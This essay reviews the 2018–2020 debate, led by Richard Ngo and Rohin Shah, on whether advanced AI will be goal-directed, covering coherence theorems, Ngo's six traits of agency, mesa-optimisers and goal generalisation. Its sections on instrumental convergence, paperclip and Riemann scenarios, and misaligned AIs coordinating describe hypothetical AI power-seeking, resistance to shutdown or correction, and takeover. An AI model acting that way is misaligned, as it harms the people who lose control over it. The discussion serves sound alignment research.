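# Richard Ngo's six traits of goal-directed agency and Rohin Shah's objections

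## 2018 to 2019: why it was disputed that advanced AI would pursue goals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. This definition doesn't mention goals. A pocket calculator is very good at arithmetic without having any goals, though a chess program at least behaves as though it wanted to win. Many arguments that AGI could be dangerous assume that it will act like the chess program but in the wider world, planning for large aims and gathering the power to achieve them. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, uses the term goal-directed agency for the traits that would lead a system to act this way. In September 2020 he listed six of them in "AGI safety from first principles", a series of online essays, and asked how likely AGI is to have them. Rohin Shah, another researcher in the field, was among those who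 objected. Both had already written about an older argument that used a theorem to try to show that intelligent systems would have goals.

### The older argument

The argument has a part about power and a part about rationality. The part about power is instrumental convergence, the thesis that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to seek the same instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to get something else. An AI whose final goal is to cure malaria and one whose final goal is to prove theorems would both do better with more money and more computers, and neither could work toward its goal after being switched off. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out an early version of the thesis in his paper "The Basic AI Drives".

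The part about rationality rests on the VNM theorem, which takes its name from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns choices between lotteries, a lottery being a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern put four conditions on an agent's preferences. The agent must be able to compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers L to M and M to N, it must prefer L to N (transitivity). If M lies between L and N in its ranking, some gamble between L and N must be exactly as good to it as M (continuity). And mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both L and M must not change which of them it prefers (independence). An agent that meets all four, they proved, chooses as if it had given each outcome o a number U(o), its utility, and always took the lottery with the highest expected utility:

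EU(L) = p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + … + pₙU(oₙ)

In an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), someone assigns a utility of 1 to an apple, 2 to an orange and 0.5 to a plum. A stranger offers them a coin toss in return for one apple. Heads gives them an orange, and tails gives them three plums. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so the person should give up the apple. The theorem does not restrict which utilities a person assigns, so someone who detests plums can satisfy it just as well.

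Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why a machine should obey the four conditions with the example of a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to exchange a mushroom slice for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom at no charge, ending with the original slice and a penny less. This is a dominated strategy, because the diner would have done strictly better by keeping the slice and the penny. A coherence argument generalises this result to any agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But he adds that a machine far more intelligent than people will look coherent to them, because they will not be able to spot its lapses.

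Put together, the two parts make a chain:

1. An agent that does not act as if maximising expected utility follows dominated strategies.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will not do that, or not in any way people could notice.
3. So people should think of it as maximising expected utility.
4. Something that maximises expected utility pursues goals.
5. For almost any goal, power is useful, so the AI will seek power.

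### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, did not dispute the steps of the argument leading to expected utility, but denied that goals follow from it. His reason is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible history of the world up to that moment. For any policy, let the utility U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent following the policy gets 1 at every step, which is the most it can get, so the policy maximises U.

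Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays $1 for each swap it likes. It starts with A and $10. It swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A, which leaves it with A and $7. Each further round costs another $3. If the agent's utility depends only on what it holds, these swaps imply that U(A, $7) > U(B, $8) > U(C, $9) > U(A, $10). The agent would therefore rather have A and $7 than A and $10, which is absurd if it values money at all.

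If the outcomes are instead whole histories, a utility function can assign 1 to the history in which the agent makes exactly those three swaps and 0 to every other history, including the one in which it keeps A and its $10. The round trip is then the best thing the agent can do, and the $3 is what it costs. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who replied to Shah in 2021, compares the agent to an airline passenger, who does not feel cheated by the fare.

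A commenter found a small flaw in the version that scores each step separately. An agent might depart from the policy once, lose 1 point, and so avoid an ending that would have deprived it of many later points. Scoring complete histories, with 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, fixes this.

Coherence alone, then, excludes no behaviour. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. Each maximises some utility function, but none has a goal in the ordinary sense. It is hard to say what exploiting them would mean, because it is hard to credit them with preferences. Shah argues that the twitching robot could still be intelligent, since it could contain an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about many outcomes without that knowledge affecting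 what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that objection relies on facts about people and how they build machines, not on the theorem.

The VNM theorem is still a useful guide for someone who already has probabilities and consistent preferences over outcomes. But what it implies depends on what counts as an outcome. Yudkowsky's diner is worse off only if the reader assumes that the slice and the penny are all that matter, because a diner who likes swapping has lost nothing.

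Shah applies the same distinction to two related arguments. Omohundro's argument for instrumental convergence assumes that systems have goals and derives expected utility maximisation from that assumption, so it cannot show that AI systems will have goals. The second argument, a common warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe, does not hold for utility functions in general. For example, a function that scores histories 1 or 0 might wrongly give a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, and this small error would do little harm. The warning is convincing when a simple function gets a high-level concept wrong, and simple functions are the ones that produce goals. Shah expects that an AI with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple.

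These arguments are compatible with AI having goals. In a review of his post about a year later, Shah wrote that people will probably build goal-directed agents, but that the VNM theorem is no reason to think so.

### What may count as an outcome

An obvious fix is to forbid utility functions over histories and allow only functions over snapshots (the state of the world at one instant). Richard Ngo (2019) examined this fix in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* and concluded that Shah was broadly right. He pointed out that the theorem concerns hypothetical preferences at a single moment, whereas the older argument concerns observed behaviour over time, so the argument needs an explanation of how the theorem extends to such behaviour.

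If outcomes are snapshots, each state of the world has a fixed utility, and its total value is that utility plus the expected value of the best course of action from there on. An agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco then looks incoherent, as Yudkowsky would want. But the restriction also excludes goals that sensible people have. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. No single snapshot settles whether she has succeeded, since records can be lost or falsified. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo thinks that people who care about keeping promises or acting honourably mostly care about histories too. No coherence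 theorem requires an agent to care about snapshots instead.

Restricting preferences to states of the world doesn't show that the traveller is incoherent either. She returns to San Francisco older and with memories of the trip, so she has never been in the same state twice and has never contradicted herself. People ignore such differences, but no coherence theorem requires a machine to. In a revised version of the post, Ngo adds that an agent indifferent between all outcomes is coherent whatever it does, and that any finite sequence of actions can be justified by some strange set of starting beliefs. Counting only the differences that people find important and the beliefs that they find reasonable would rule out these cases, but those judgements are not part of the theorem. Ngo advised giving up formal coherence as a predictor of behaviour and talking about goal-directedness, which is at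 least openly subjective.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a good deal on decision theory, tried to defend the argument in a comment under the post. He proposed defining an outcome as a set of histories that no optimisation process in our part of the universe would distinguish between. Two robots that twitch in different random sequences then produce the same outcome, because no process that might have shaped either robot would distinguish between the sequences. No utility function can therefore single out one sequence, and Shah's construction fails. The $3 round also fails if no such process optimises for swapping itself, because the agent just ends up with A and less money.

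This does give the claim content, but Ngo replied that the content comes from empirical facts about which goals are likely, and that coherence arguments do not help much once someone is arguing from those facts. His reply seems right, but it is a weaker objection than it may appear, because training is an optimisation process and researchers can investigate what it rewards.

Dai also doubted that Shah was arguing against Yudkowsky's actual claim. That claim was about agents that have been through strong and general optimisation. Yudkowsky had described how a powerful AI might not meet that condition, and had put the chance that a powerful enough agent would meet it at 75%. Shah answered that he was fairly confident he had understood the gist, and that the belief he was arguing against was common enough among people in AI safety to need refuting whether or not Yudkowsky held it.

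### When a goal is the best description

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), accepts that Shah's argument is sound but thinks it misses a connection. Anything can be modelled as maximising expected utility, but this is a good way to model very few things. A short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts the twitching robot as well as a very long one that simulates the world and searches for the action whose consequences score 1. A chess program, however, is easier to predict by asking what move one would make in order to win than by working through its source code by hand, which would take far longer. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed when the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as maximising expected utility, and that it seems goal-directed to a given person when modelling it this way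 is that person's best way of predicting it. He expects most systems that are goal-directed by this definition to seek computing power and their own survival.

Shah replied that the same argument would apply to a laptop. Many people with no technical training, including some of his relatives, can best predict a laptop by supposing that it wants something, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. This objection counts against the definition that depends on the observer, but less against the one based on the shortest program, since the shortest program that predicts a laptop presumably describes a machine. Another commenter raised a more practical difficulty. To find out whether a proposed AI fits the definition, one must first work out how it would behave, and by then one could directly answer the question that matters, whether it would deceive people and turn on them. Shah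 also saw no conflict between Fernandez's argument and his own post, because he had wanted people to base the case for AI risk on goals instead of utility functions, and Fernandez was doing so.

### Reasons to expect goals all the same

In January 2019 Shah turned from what intelligence implies to what people are likely to build. The most obvious reason to expect AI to have goals is economic. People want machines that help them reach their goals, and when a machine is much more intelligent than its owner, the owner does best to let it make most of the decisions. Shah notes that this only requires the person and the machine together to pursue a goal. A person could decide each morning what the machine should do and have it plan no further than that evening. The machine would then do useful work without having long-term aims, though Shah does not call this safe, since a day of very powerful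 optimisation could do great harm.

Goals also help an AI system exceed human performance. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, found its famous move 37 by searching for ways to win, and Shah knew of few other methods that could take AI beyond human level. He thought this was a good argument but still wanted people to look for alternatives, such as running human-like reasoning for longer than any human could.

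Shah guessed that the most likely route to superhuman AI was reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much numerical reward as possible. In theory, such a system maximises reward for the rest of time. The agents of 2019 fell well short of this. They repeated what had worked before, coped badly with new situations, and learned within episodes that came to an end. Training an AI chief executive this way would require running it through a great many complete terms in the job. Shah therefore expected that such an AI would need some other training method, which might or might not produce goals.

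Shah gave less weight to the fact that humans, the one clear case of general intelligence, have goals. Humans are a sample of one, or a few more if octopuses and other clever animals count, and evolution produced all of them by a blind search that AI developers need not copy. He was also puzzled by the argument that people would build goal-directed AI because goals make a system predictable. Knowing a system's goal can help predict the outcome without predicting its actions, just as one can predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a game of chess without predicting his moves. But if goal-directed AI tends towards catastrophe, being able to predict that outcome is not a good reason to build it.

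Shah concluded that there are good reasons to expect goal-directed AI "by default", and that researchers should therefore look for other designs with the same abilities. One candidate was an AI that learns to imitate a person. Wei Dai argued that to predict what a person with goals would do in a new situation, the imitator would have to do much the same reasoning as the person, and would thus acquire goals too. Shah partly agreed, but he described an assistant that helps him pursue X and switches to Y when he changes his mind. This assistant did not seem to him to be directed at X in the way that matters. It would lack some of the usual instrumental goals, such as resisting its owner's change of mind.

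In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, Shah put the chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimising against people at very roughly 90%, even with no further effort from those then working to protect the long-term future. He later wrote that deep reinforcement learning seemed a more plausible road to AGI than it had when he wrote the posts, and that powerful AI with goals therefore seemed more likely, though still not certain.

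## September 2020: Ngo's six traits and how likely AGI is to have them

By 2019 Shah had based the case for expecting AI to have goals on how people will build it rather than on theorems, and Ngo had advised talking about goal-directedness instead of coherence. Ngo tried to do that properly in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), which is about 15,000 words long. He wrote it out of dissatisfaction with what he had read, because the early arguments about AGI seemed to him less relevant to modern machine learning and the later ones were short and scattered.

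Ngo defends what he calls the "second species" argument. People control the world because of their intelligence, and they might lose that control to machines that have more of it. (Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, calls this the gorilla problem, since the future of gorillas now depends on people.) The argument has four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
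2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Once such AIs exist, they will take control of the future away from people.

Ngo claims a "significant chance" that all four premises will come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. In premise 1, intelligence means only the ability to do well on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Premise 2 concerns whether a system has any motivation to use that ability, which Ngo analyzes using the six traits.

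### Power and goals

"Goals and Agency", the part of *AGI safety from first principles* that deals with premise 2, begins with three ways AIs might gain power over people. They might seek it as an instrumental goal, want it for its own sake, or acquire it without aiming for it, for example because people handed it to them. Ngo uses the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's term "influence-seeking" for AIs that want power, whether as a means or as an end. He focuses mostly on power as a means, as most of the earlier debate did.

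The argument from instrumental convergence applies only to an agent whose final goals are large enough to benefit from resources, new technology and self-preservation, and which keeps pursuing these even when this leads to extreme outcomes. An AI with small goals, or with the goal of following certain rules, might meet neither condition. Ngo doubts that people's own experience proves much about the link between goals and power, though the link seems obvious to them because they earn and save money. Evolution gave humans a direct appetite for power, along with other short-term drives, so it is hard to tell how much of their striving comes from reasoning about distant aims. Humans conquered the planet without anyone having to plan it over centuries, as many individuals each invented a slightly better tool or explored slightly further.

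Ngo also separates a system's design objective, which is what it was selected to do well at, from the system's own goals. Developers can choose a design objective without knowing whether the trained system has any goals of its own. Insects, for example, sustain complex societies through instincts that evolution gave them, without understanding how those societies work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension", and Ngo thinks the phrase also fits image classifiers and probably AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two programs that learned to play video games at a very high level. In the same way, an AI that traded shares brilliantly without understanding its effect on society could gain a great deal of power without aiming to.

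### Existing definitions of agency

Ngo considers three existing accounts of what it means for a system to have a goal of its own and finds none of them adequate. He spends little time on expected utility, because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function.

Dennett's answer is the intentional stance, predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Fernandez's test for goal-directedness was close to this. Ngo objects that this works only if the observer already has a fair idea of what goals the system is likely to have. That is easy with a chess program, because somebody built it to win. Nobody has such prior knowledge about a neural network with a trillion parameters, and assuming that it has human goals would assume the very thing in dispute. Ngo does agree with Dennett that calling a system an agent is a choice of model, useful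 only at some levels of description.

Utility functions and the intentional stance also make no allowance for bounded rationality. A system can be trying to achieve something and still not take the best action. If a beginner at chess loses her queen, her moves fit the theory that she wants to win and plays badly, but they also fit the theory that she wants to lose the queen. Only the thinking behind the moves could decide between the two. Ngo therefore prefers a cognitive definition of agency, which refers to how a system works inside, to a behavioural one, which refers only to what it does. He took the same view of intelligence in a discussion under *AGI safety from first principles*, where he held that a cognitive definition would be much more valuable even if it ranked every possible agent in the same order as a behavioural one. A cognitive definition of agency is also more practical for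 machines that do not exist yet, because nobody can observe their behaviour, but people can ask whether a given kind of training would teach them to plan.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had already offered a cognitive definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective that it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. A construction like Shah's would assign the cap the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but Hubinger and colleagues think such an objective is neither interesting nor useful to know. When training produces a neural network that runs its own search, they call the network a mesa-optimiser. Its objective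 may differ from the one that the training rewarded.

Ngo thought this definition was a promising start but had two faults. It is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also doesn't distinguish a human planner from gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its score. Gradient descent searches for something that scores well, but it has no model of the world and no plans for it, so a category that includes it is too broad for predicting which systems will seek power. Evan Hubinger himself, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), described optimisation as "notoriously difficult to define". His paper had left open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing an objective coherently.

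### The six traits

Ngo lists six abilities, each a matter of degree, that a goal-directed system would have to apply. He offers the list as a starting point and does not claim that it is precise or complete.

A system has *self-awareness* if it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. In people, intelligence seems inseparable from a first-person point of view. But an AGI that learned from abstract, third-person data could build a highly sophisticated model of the world that doesn't include the AGI. Ngo suggests that a sufficiently advanced language model or physics model might be like this.

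*Planning* is considering a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones, and *consequentialism* is choosing between them mainly by the value of their outcomes. Ngo uses the second word to describe an agent's preferences, not, as philosophers usually do, for a theory of what makes actions right. An agent may be able to plan but often not bother, as people do, or its training may have limited the plans it considers. A question-answering system, for instance, might consider only plans for working out one subproblem and then the next. Ngo finds it natural to expect consequentialism in agents whose reward depends on the state of the world, though humans are far from fully consequentialist, since they often obey rules whatever the result.

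*Scale* requires the agent's choice of plan to be sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods. An agent that cares only about small-scale events may ignore the long-term effects of its actions.

Ngo uses *coherence* to mean that the system is internally unified behind the single plan it judges best, a sense that has little to do with the VNM theorem. People lack coherence when their gut reactions conflict with their considered judgement, or when their goals change a lot over time. These conflicts may be an accident of human evolution, but Ngo does not rule out an AGI with separate internal modules that interfere with each other.

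The last trait, *flexibility*, is the ability to adapt plans as circumstances change. Ngo calls agents that lack it "sphexish", after the digger wasp *Sphex*, which in a well-known story inspects its burrow again every time an experimenter moves its prey. Inflexible agents might arise where one initial plan is usually enough, or where many AIs draw up a plan together and a single AI carries it out but can't rethink it very well.

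Ngo rates several systems by these criteria, though not always trait by trait. In the table below, ratings marked with an asterisk are inferred from his definitions, and the rest are his own.

| System | Self-awareness | Planning | Consequentialism | Scale | Coherence | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | probably none | probably none | probably none | probably none | probably none | probably none |
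| GPS navigator | none* | slight* | limited | none* | slight* | slight* |
| Question-answering system | not required | not required | not required | not required | not required | not required |
| Most animals | some | little* | some | little* | some | varies* |
| Traditional idea of AGI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The navigator is somewhat consequentialist because it reroutes drivers according to traffic. Ngo adds that it perhaps has some of the other traits slightly, but does not say which. It would take a small step towards self-awareness if it allowed for traffic jams that its own advice would cause. The entries for the question-answering system show which traits it could lack, but someone could also build one with all six.

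Ngo uses "goal-directed agency" in two ways. He first uses it for whatever makes an agent seek power as a means, including large enough final goals and a willingness to go to extremes. A few paragraphs later, he uses it for the six traits. Ngo recognises that a highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never seek influence, and that an AI that wanted power for its own sake might seek it while lacking many of the traits. So an AI that scores high on all six is capable of seeking power as a means to something else, but whether it does so depends on what it wants.

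### How likely AGI is to have them

Ngo estimates how likely an AGI is to have the six traits by looking at how AI systems are trained rather than how they are designed, because he thinks too little is known about cognition to judge from the design. For example, he predicts that an AGI without a built-in model of its environment would end up planning with an implicit one anyway, and that in an AGI with a built-in model, the model would be so abstract that the architecture would reveal very little about the thinking. He believes that more intelligent systems will acquire the traits more easily, but that how agentic the most advanced AIs become will depend on how people train them.

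Ngo's central claim is that agency is a set of capabilities and "won't arise without selection for it". The language models of 2020 could already answer a wide range of questions, and Ngo could imagine them improving until they answered questions that no human could, without having any of the six traits. He compares this to the human visual system, which does very useful cognition but is not very goal-directed in its own right. He also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and vice versa. He thinks even reinforcement learning might not produce all the traits in systems that mainly learn to answer questions.

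On the other hand, Ngo suggests that some kinds of training do select for agency. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to pursue their goals in an open-ended environment. The closest equivalent for AI would be reinforcement learning in a complex simulated world, or perhaps in very long conversations. Agents that think about the distant effects of their actions will generally do better there. Competition would strengthen this selection, because an agent with adversaries has to keep revising its plans and benefits from looking further ahead than they do. But Ngo cautions that interaction between many agents is hard to predict, and that among humans it also produced altruism.

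Hubinger and colleagues had already given a simple model of why varied environments favour systems that search for themselves. Suppose that training can apply P units of optimisation in total and that the system will meet N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend f(x) units on building a system that does x units of search of its own in whatever situation it meets, and must spread the remainder over all N. The optimisation that reaches each situation is then

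(P − f(x)) / N + x

For example, suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With one situation, the best x is 0.5, which raises the total only from 100 with training alone to 100.25, so search barely helps. With ten situations, the best x is 5, which raises the total from 10 to 12.5. With twenty, the total is highest when all of P goes into building the search, which doubles it from 5 to 10.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Its conclusion concerns search, which is roughly Ngo's planning and consequentialism, and gives no reason to expect self-awareness or large-scale goals. The researchers also point out that developers at the time spent far more computation on training a model than on running it, which favoured ready-made rules of thumb over search.

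Ngo also expected that, if several kinds of training could lead to AGI, economic pressure would favour those that produce the most agentic systems, because these would be the most useful. The broader an AI's task, the more it helps if the AI can work out how to achieve the aim in ways it wasn't trained for. For example, people might get far more use out of an AI that wanted to help them understand the world than out of one that was only good at giving accurate answers. This argument assumes that alignment problems do not become serious until AGI is close, since buyers would hardly pay extra for an AI that had begun to work against them. Ngo thought that most safety researchers would prefer to see less agentic AGIs first and use them to help align the more agentic ones. Some had worked on limiting agency directly, for example through quantilisation, in which a system picks at random from the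 better options instead of always taking the best. Ngo thought that unclear concepts had held this work back.

An AI that could modify itself would have its own reason to become more agentic, since agency helps in achieving goals. People already try, in limited ways, to make themselves more agentic. The argument assumes the AI already has goals, so it bears much more on how far agency might grow than on whether it appears.

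### From small tasks to large goals

None of this yet gives an AI large-scale goals, and training will not select for them directly, because developers cannot train an AI on tasks whose consequences unfold worldwide over decades. Ngo still thinks that goals learned on small tasks will probably generalise to larger ones. His evidence is that evolution never favoured people for caring about events centuries ahead or on the other side of the world, yet some people now spend their lives trying to affect both. This shows that goals can generalise in this way, but it is weak evidence of how often they would in a machine with a different history. Ngo also expects researchers to aim for such generalisation deliberately, because an AI that ran a company would need to weigh consequences over years or decades.

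To explain how it might happen, Ngo drops utility functions and treats goals as framed in the agent's own concepts, which may be of outcomes, rules or its own thought processes. When the agent extends these concepts to new circumstances, its goals extend too. An agent trained in a simulation might transfer its attitudes towards simulated objects to their counterparts in the much larger real world. Ngo compares this to a person who discovers that they have been living in a simulation and leaves it. By default, they would still want good food and fulfilling relationships. The agent might also come to frame its goal more broadly. If training always rewards it for gathering resources, it might come to want as many as possible.

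Training data can leave open which concept an agent has learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. Going to doors and going to red things earn the same reward, so only a maze with blue doors would reveal which the agent was pursuing. A summary of Ngo's argument, *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles* (2022), describes an agent that learns to gather cubes in a world of simple shapes. In the real world, where nothing is a perfect cube, it might gather anything that is not round, or perhaps resources in general. The final step is weak because an agent that collects more kinds of object can still be content with a small pile. Ngo calls the description of such generalisation "difficult and speculative", and admits that predicting behaviour from an agent's concepts looks intractable. He hopes developers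 can instil basic values that keep the agent's higher-level reasoning safe.

### Groups of AIs

A collection of AIs could have the six traits jointly, without any one neural network having all of them. Ngo thinks a group trained mainly to cooperate might be a goal-directed agent even if no member was very agentic. Competition between members during training would make the group less coherent, but it would also teach each member to seek influence over the others. Such a group might be no safer, since humanity took over the world without a unified plan.

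If the members had never trained together, their ability to cooperate would depend on how well their other skills carried over. AIs with misaligned goals would have a reason to coordinate as long as humans and aligned AIs held most of the power, and they might be able to do so in ways people can't. For example, one could send another a copy of itself to inspect, as proof that it would keep its word. Copies of a single agent would understand each other well and largely share their goals, so researchers might be able to predict the group's behaviour from the original's. A group of specialists could be much more agentic than any of its members, in which case a subset might be easier to deploy safely.

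### Ngo's confidence

In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranks his four premises by how confident he is in each, assuming the earlier ones hold. He is most confident that people will build superhuman intelligence and least confident that it will pursue large-scale goals. He also describes the mechanism behind such goals cautiously, saying that many training environments reinforce goal-directedness and that the resulting goals will "sometimes" grow in scope. He accepts that his arguments about goals may rely too much on comparing AGI to humans, but he sees no clear way to reason about such systems without doing so. The main reason to expect AGI to matter so much is what intelligence did for humans, who also had a relentless drive to survive and thrive.

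He wants people to take the argument seriously despite these doubts, and borrows an analogy from Russell. If people received a message from space saying that aliens would land within the next century, they should prepare even if they were unsure that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile. Ngo does not extend this reasoning to very small probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1%, he writes, the field's concepts and arguments would probably contain some fundamental confusion, which researchers would need to clear up before trying to make AI safer.

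## Late 2020: the objections of Shah and other commenters, and Ngo's replies

Ngo circulated a draft of his essays as an online document, and other researchers commented on it. He later published most of the substantive discussions in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, including some about passages he had cut. More comments appeared under the published essays.

### Shah's objections

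Shah objected to particular arguments but thought that Ngo's overall case succeeded. In a summary for his newsletter, he called it a good "updated case" for AI risk, focused on systems trained with machine learning. He would have made somewhat different points, but he thought Ngo's were enough to show that humanity has work to do if it wants its AI systems to be aligned, meaning that they try to do what people want.

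One of them concerned the VNM theorem again. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, had given a bitcoin miner as an example of a program that plainly optimises. A miner takes a block of transactions, adds a number to it and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a string of digits that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The miner tries different numbers until the output is below a set threshold. If one input in a trillion succeeds, this takes a trillion attempts on average. A simple hashing program does the same calculation only once, on whatever input it gets.

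Shah objected that the theorem gives no reason to expect AGI to resemble the miner more than the hasher, since under his 2018 construction the hasher also maximises a utility function. He did expect AGI to be more like the miner, but for other reasons. The objection is correct, but it does little to weaken Ngo's position because he had already given up on the theorem. Tallinn's example also helps explain why Ngo wanted more than a definition of optimisation. The miner fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it searches for inputs that do well by a criterion written into its code. But it has no model of itself as part of the world, and its search doesn't include options such as getting a second computer.

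Shah also doubted Ngo's use of Moravec's paradox. Ngo had argued that goals and desires are among the most deeply ingrained features of human thought, so it might be easier to build machines that do scientific research than machines that want things. Shah thought the paradox did not seem to hold for neural networks. When the roboticist Hans Moravec described it in the 1980s, computers could play checkers well but could not see or move as well as a small child. By 2020 neural networks could recognise faces and speech, but no machine could run a research project.

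This objection does not refute Ngo's main claim that agency will not arise unless training selects for it. Neural networks learned to recognise faces because people trained them to. But the objection removes a reason to think that goals would be harder to train than research ability. Ngo relied on the paradox again in the comments under *AGI safety from first principles*, where he guessed that an AI's goals would have more in common with high-level human thought than with low-level thought, but added that he was still "pretty confused about this".

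Shah's objection to the word "generalises" is more serious. He held that the word means little unless one states which behaviour carries over to which situation. If an agent learned to gather resources in a simulation, its skill at finding them might carry over to the real world, and so might a habit of stopping once it has a hundred. Both would be generalisation, but Ngo's argument requires a desire for as many resources as possible to carry over. Shah noted in his newsletter summary that nobody yet knew how to predict how likely this is.

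Shah also had trouble seeing the point of Ngo's discussion of how AI would move beyond human level. Ngo explained that humans became smart through cultural evolution, which the standard arguments ignored. He therefore expected much to depend on how AGIs interact by copying themselves, learning from one another and helping build their successors. Shah could not see how this was relevant to the rest of the argument and offered to leave it out of his summary. The discussion matters mainly for Ngo's claim that a group of AIs could be more agentic than its members.

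### Whether training would lead an AI to seek power

Ngo had suggested that a system trained to answer questions might surpass humans without having any of the six traits. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, raised the possibility of a predictor that seizes control to predict better. Yudkowsky had made a related argument in 2008. Very good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to pay attention to and think about. Those decisions serve the goal of predicting accurately, and most goals are easier to achieve with control over people and resources. A predictor with that control could predict better by adding computers or making the world simpler.

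Ngo replied that a language model in 2020 learned mostly by guessing the next word in existing documents. Its guesses could not change those documents, so training rewarded it for guessing well and never for making the world easier to predict. It might still have acquired a broader goal by accident, but even if power would be useful to a predictor, that does not show that training will produce a predictor that seeks power. This answer is much weaker for a system that acts during training and sees the results, because training can then reward it for changing its surroundings.

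A commenter under *AGI safety from first principles* compared Ngo's position to an objection by Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had criticised the classic arguments for AI risk. One of those arguments is that a system that controls n variables, but has an objective that depends on only k of them, will often push the other n − k to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those. Garfinkel objected that such arguments describe most of the agents that could exist, but are only weak evidence that people will build a dangerous one, because developers do not choose designs at random. Ngo liked the comparison but said that Garfinkel's objection had not inspired him. He had mostly wanted a better definition of agency, so that he could describe highly agentic AIs that lack large-scale goals.

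Another commenter objected that the six traits leave out emotion, pain and pleasure, although every agent known so far is a living thing that evolved with them. This objection has less force because Ngo wanted to know which systems would seek power, not what agency is like in animals, and it is not obvious that a system needs feelings to seek power. The same commenter argued, more persuasively, that an AI might displace people "on autopilot" without being an agent in Ngo's sense. Ngo had already named this possibility and left it mostly outside his argument, so an AI that scores low on the six traits could still be unsafe.

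### Whether scale belongs to the goal or to the agent

Ngo had written that instrumental convergence leads to danger only when an agent's final goals are large enough. One reader was surprised that he had not discussed two well-known examples that seem to contradict this. In one, an AI whose final goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers that was unproved in 2020, turns the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into a computer to work on it. In the other, an AI managing a factory aims to make as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. If goals this modest give an AI reason to seize everything, it is hard to see what would count as a small-scale goal.

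Ngo replied that the examples skip the most important part, which is what it means to "give an AI a goal". Suppose an AI gets a reward each time it solves a maths problem, and all it can do during training is think. It might come to want the problems solved by any means, or to want to solve them by thinking. Training would reward both equally, but Ngo would call only the first goal large-scale. The reader asked whether power-seeking might emerge anyway, since humans launched rockets without being trained to. Ngo did not rule this out. He said it was unclear what goals such training would produce, but that people could not simply assume a goal "devoid of all context".

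To explain what he meant by context, he imagined wanting to put a cup on a table. If this somehow required him to bring about world peace, he would shrug and give up. He thought this was because of how thinking works, not because he had safe values, since a thought about putting a cup on a table already includes a rough idea of which cup, which table and what sort of actions are involved.

His other example was getting a coffee. Ordering ten coffees instead of one might raise the chance of getting at least one by 1%. A person might order only one to save money, or because they never thought of the task as maximizing the probability of getting a coffee, only as getting one. Ngo observed that some people treat all their goals this way, and asked why an AI could not do the same.

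These two explanations predict the same behaviour unless an agent is so rich or powerful that nine more coffees cost it practically nothing. In that case, an agent that had held back only because of the expense would order them, whereas one that just wanted a coffee would still order one. Ngo's reply to the Riemann example depends on AIs being of the second kind, and he was "pretty uncertain" whether training would produce them by default. But he thought such limits were more natural for tasks like managing a specific factory or solving a specific maths problem.

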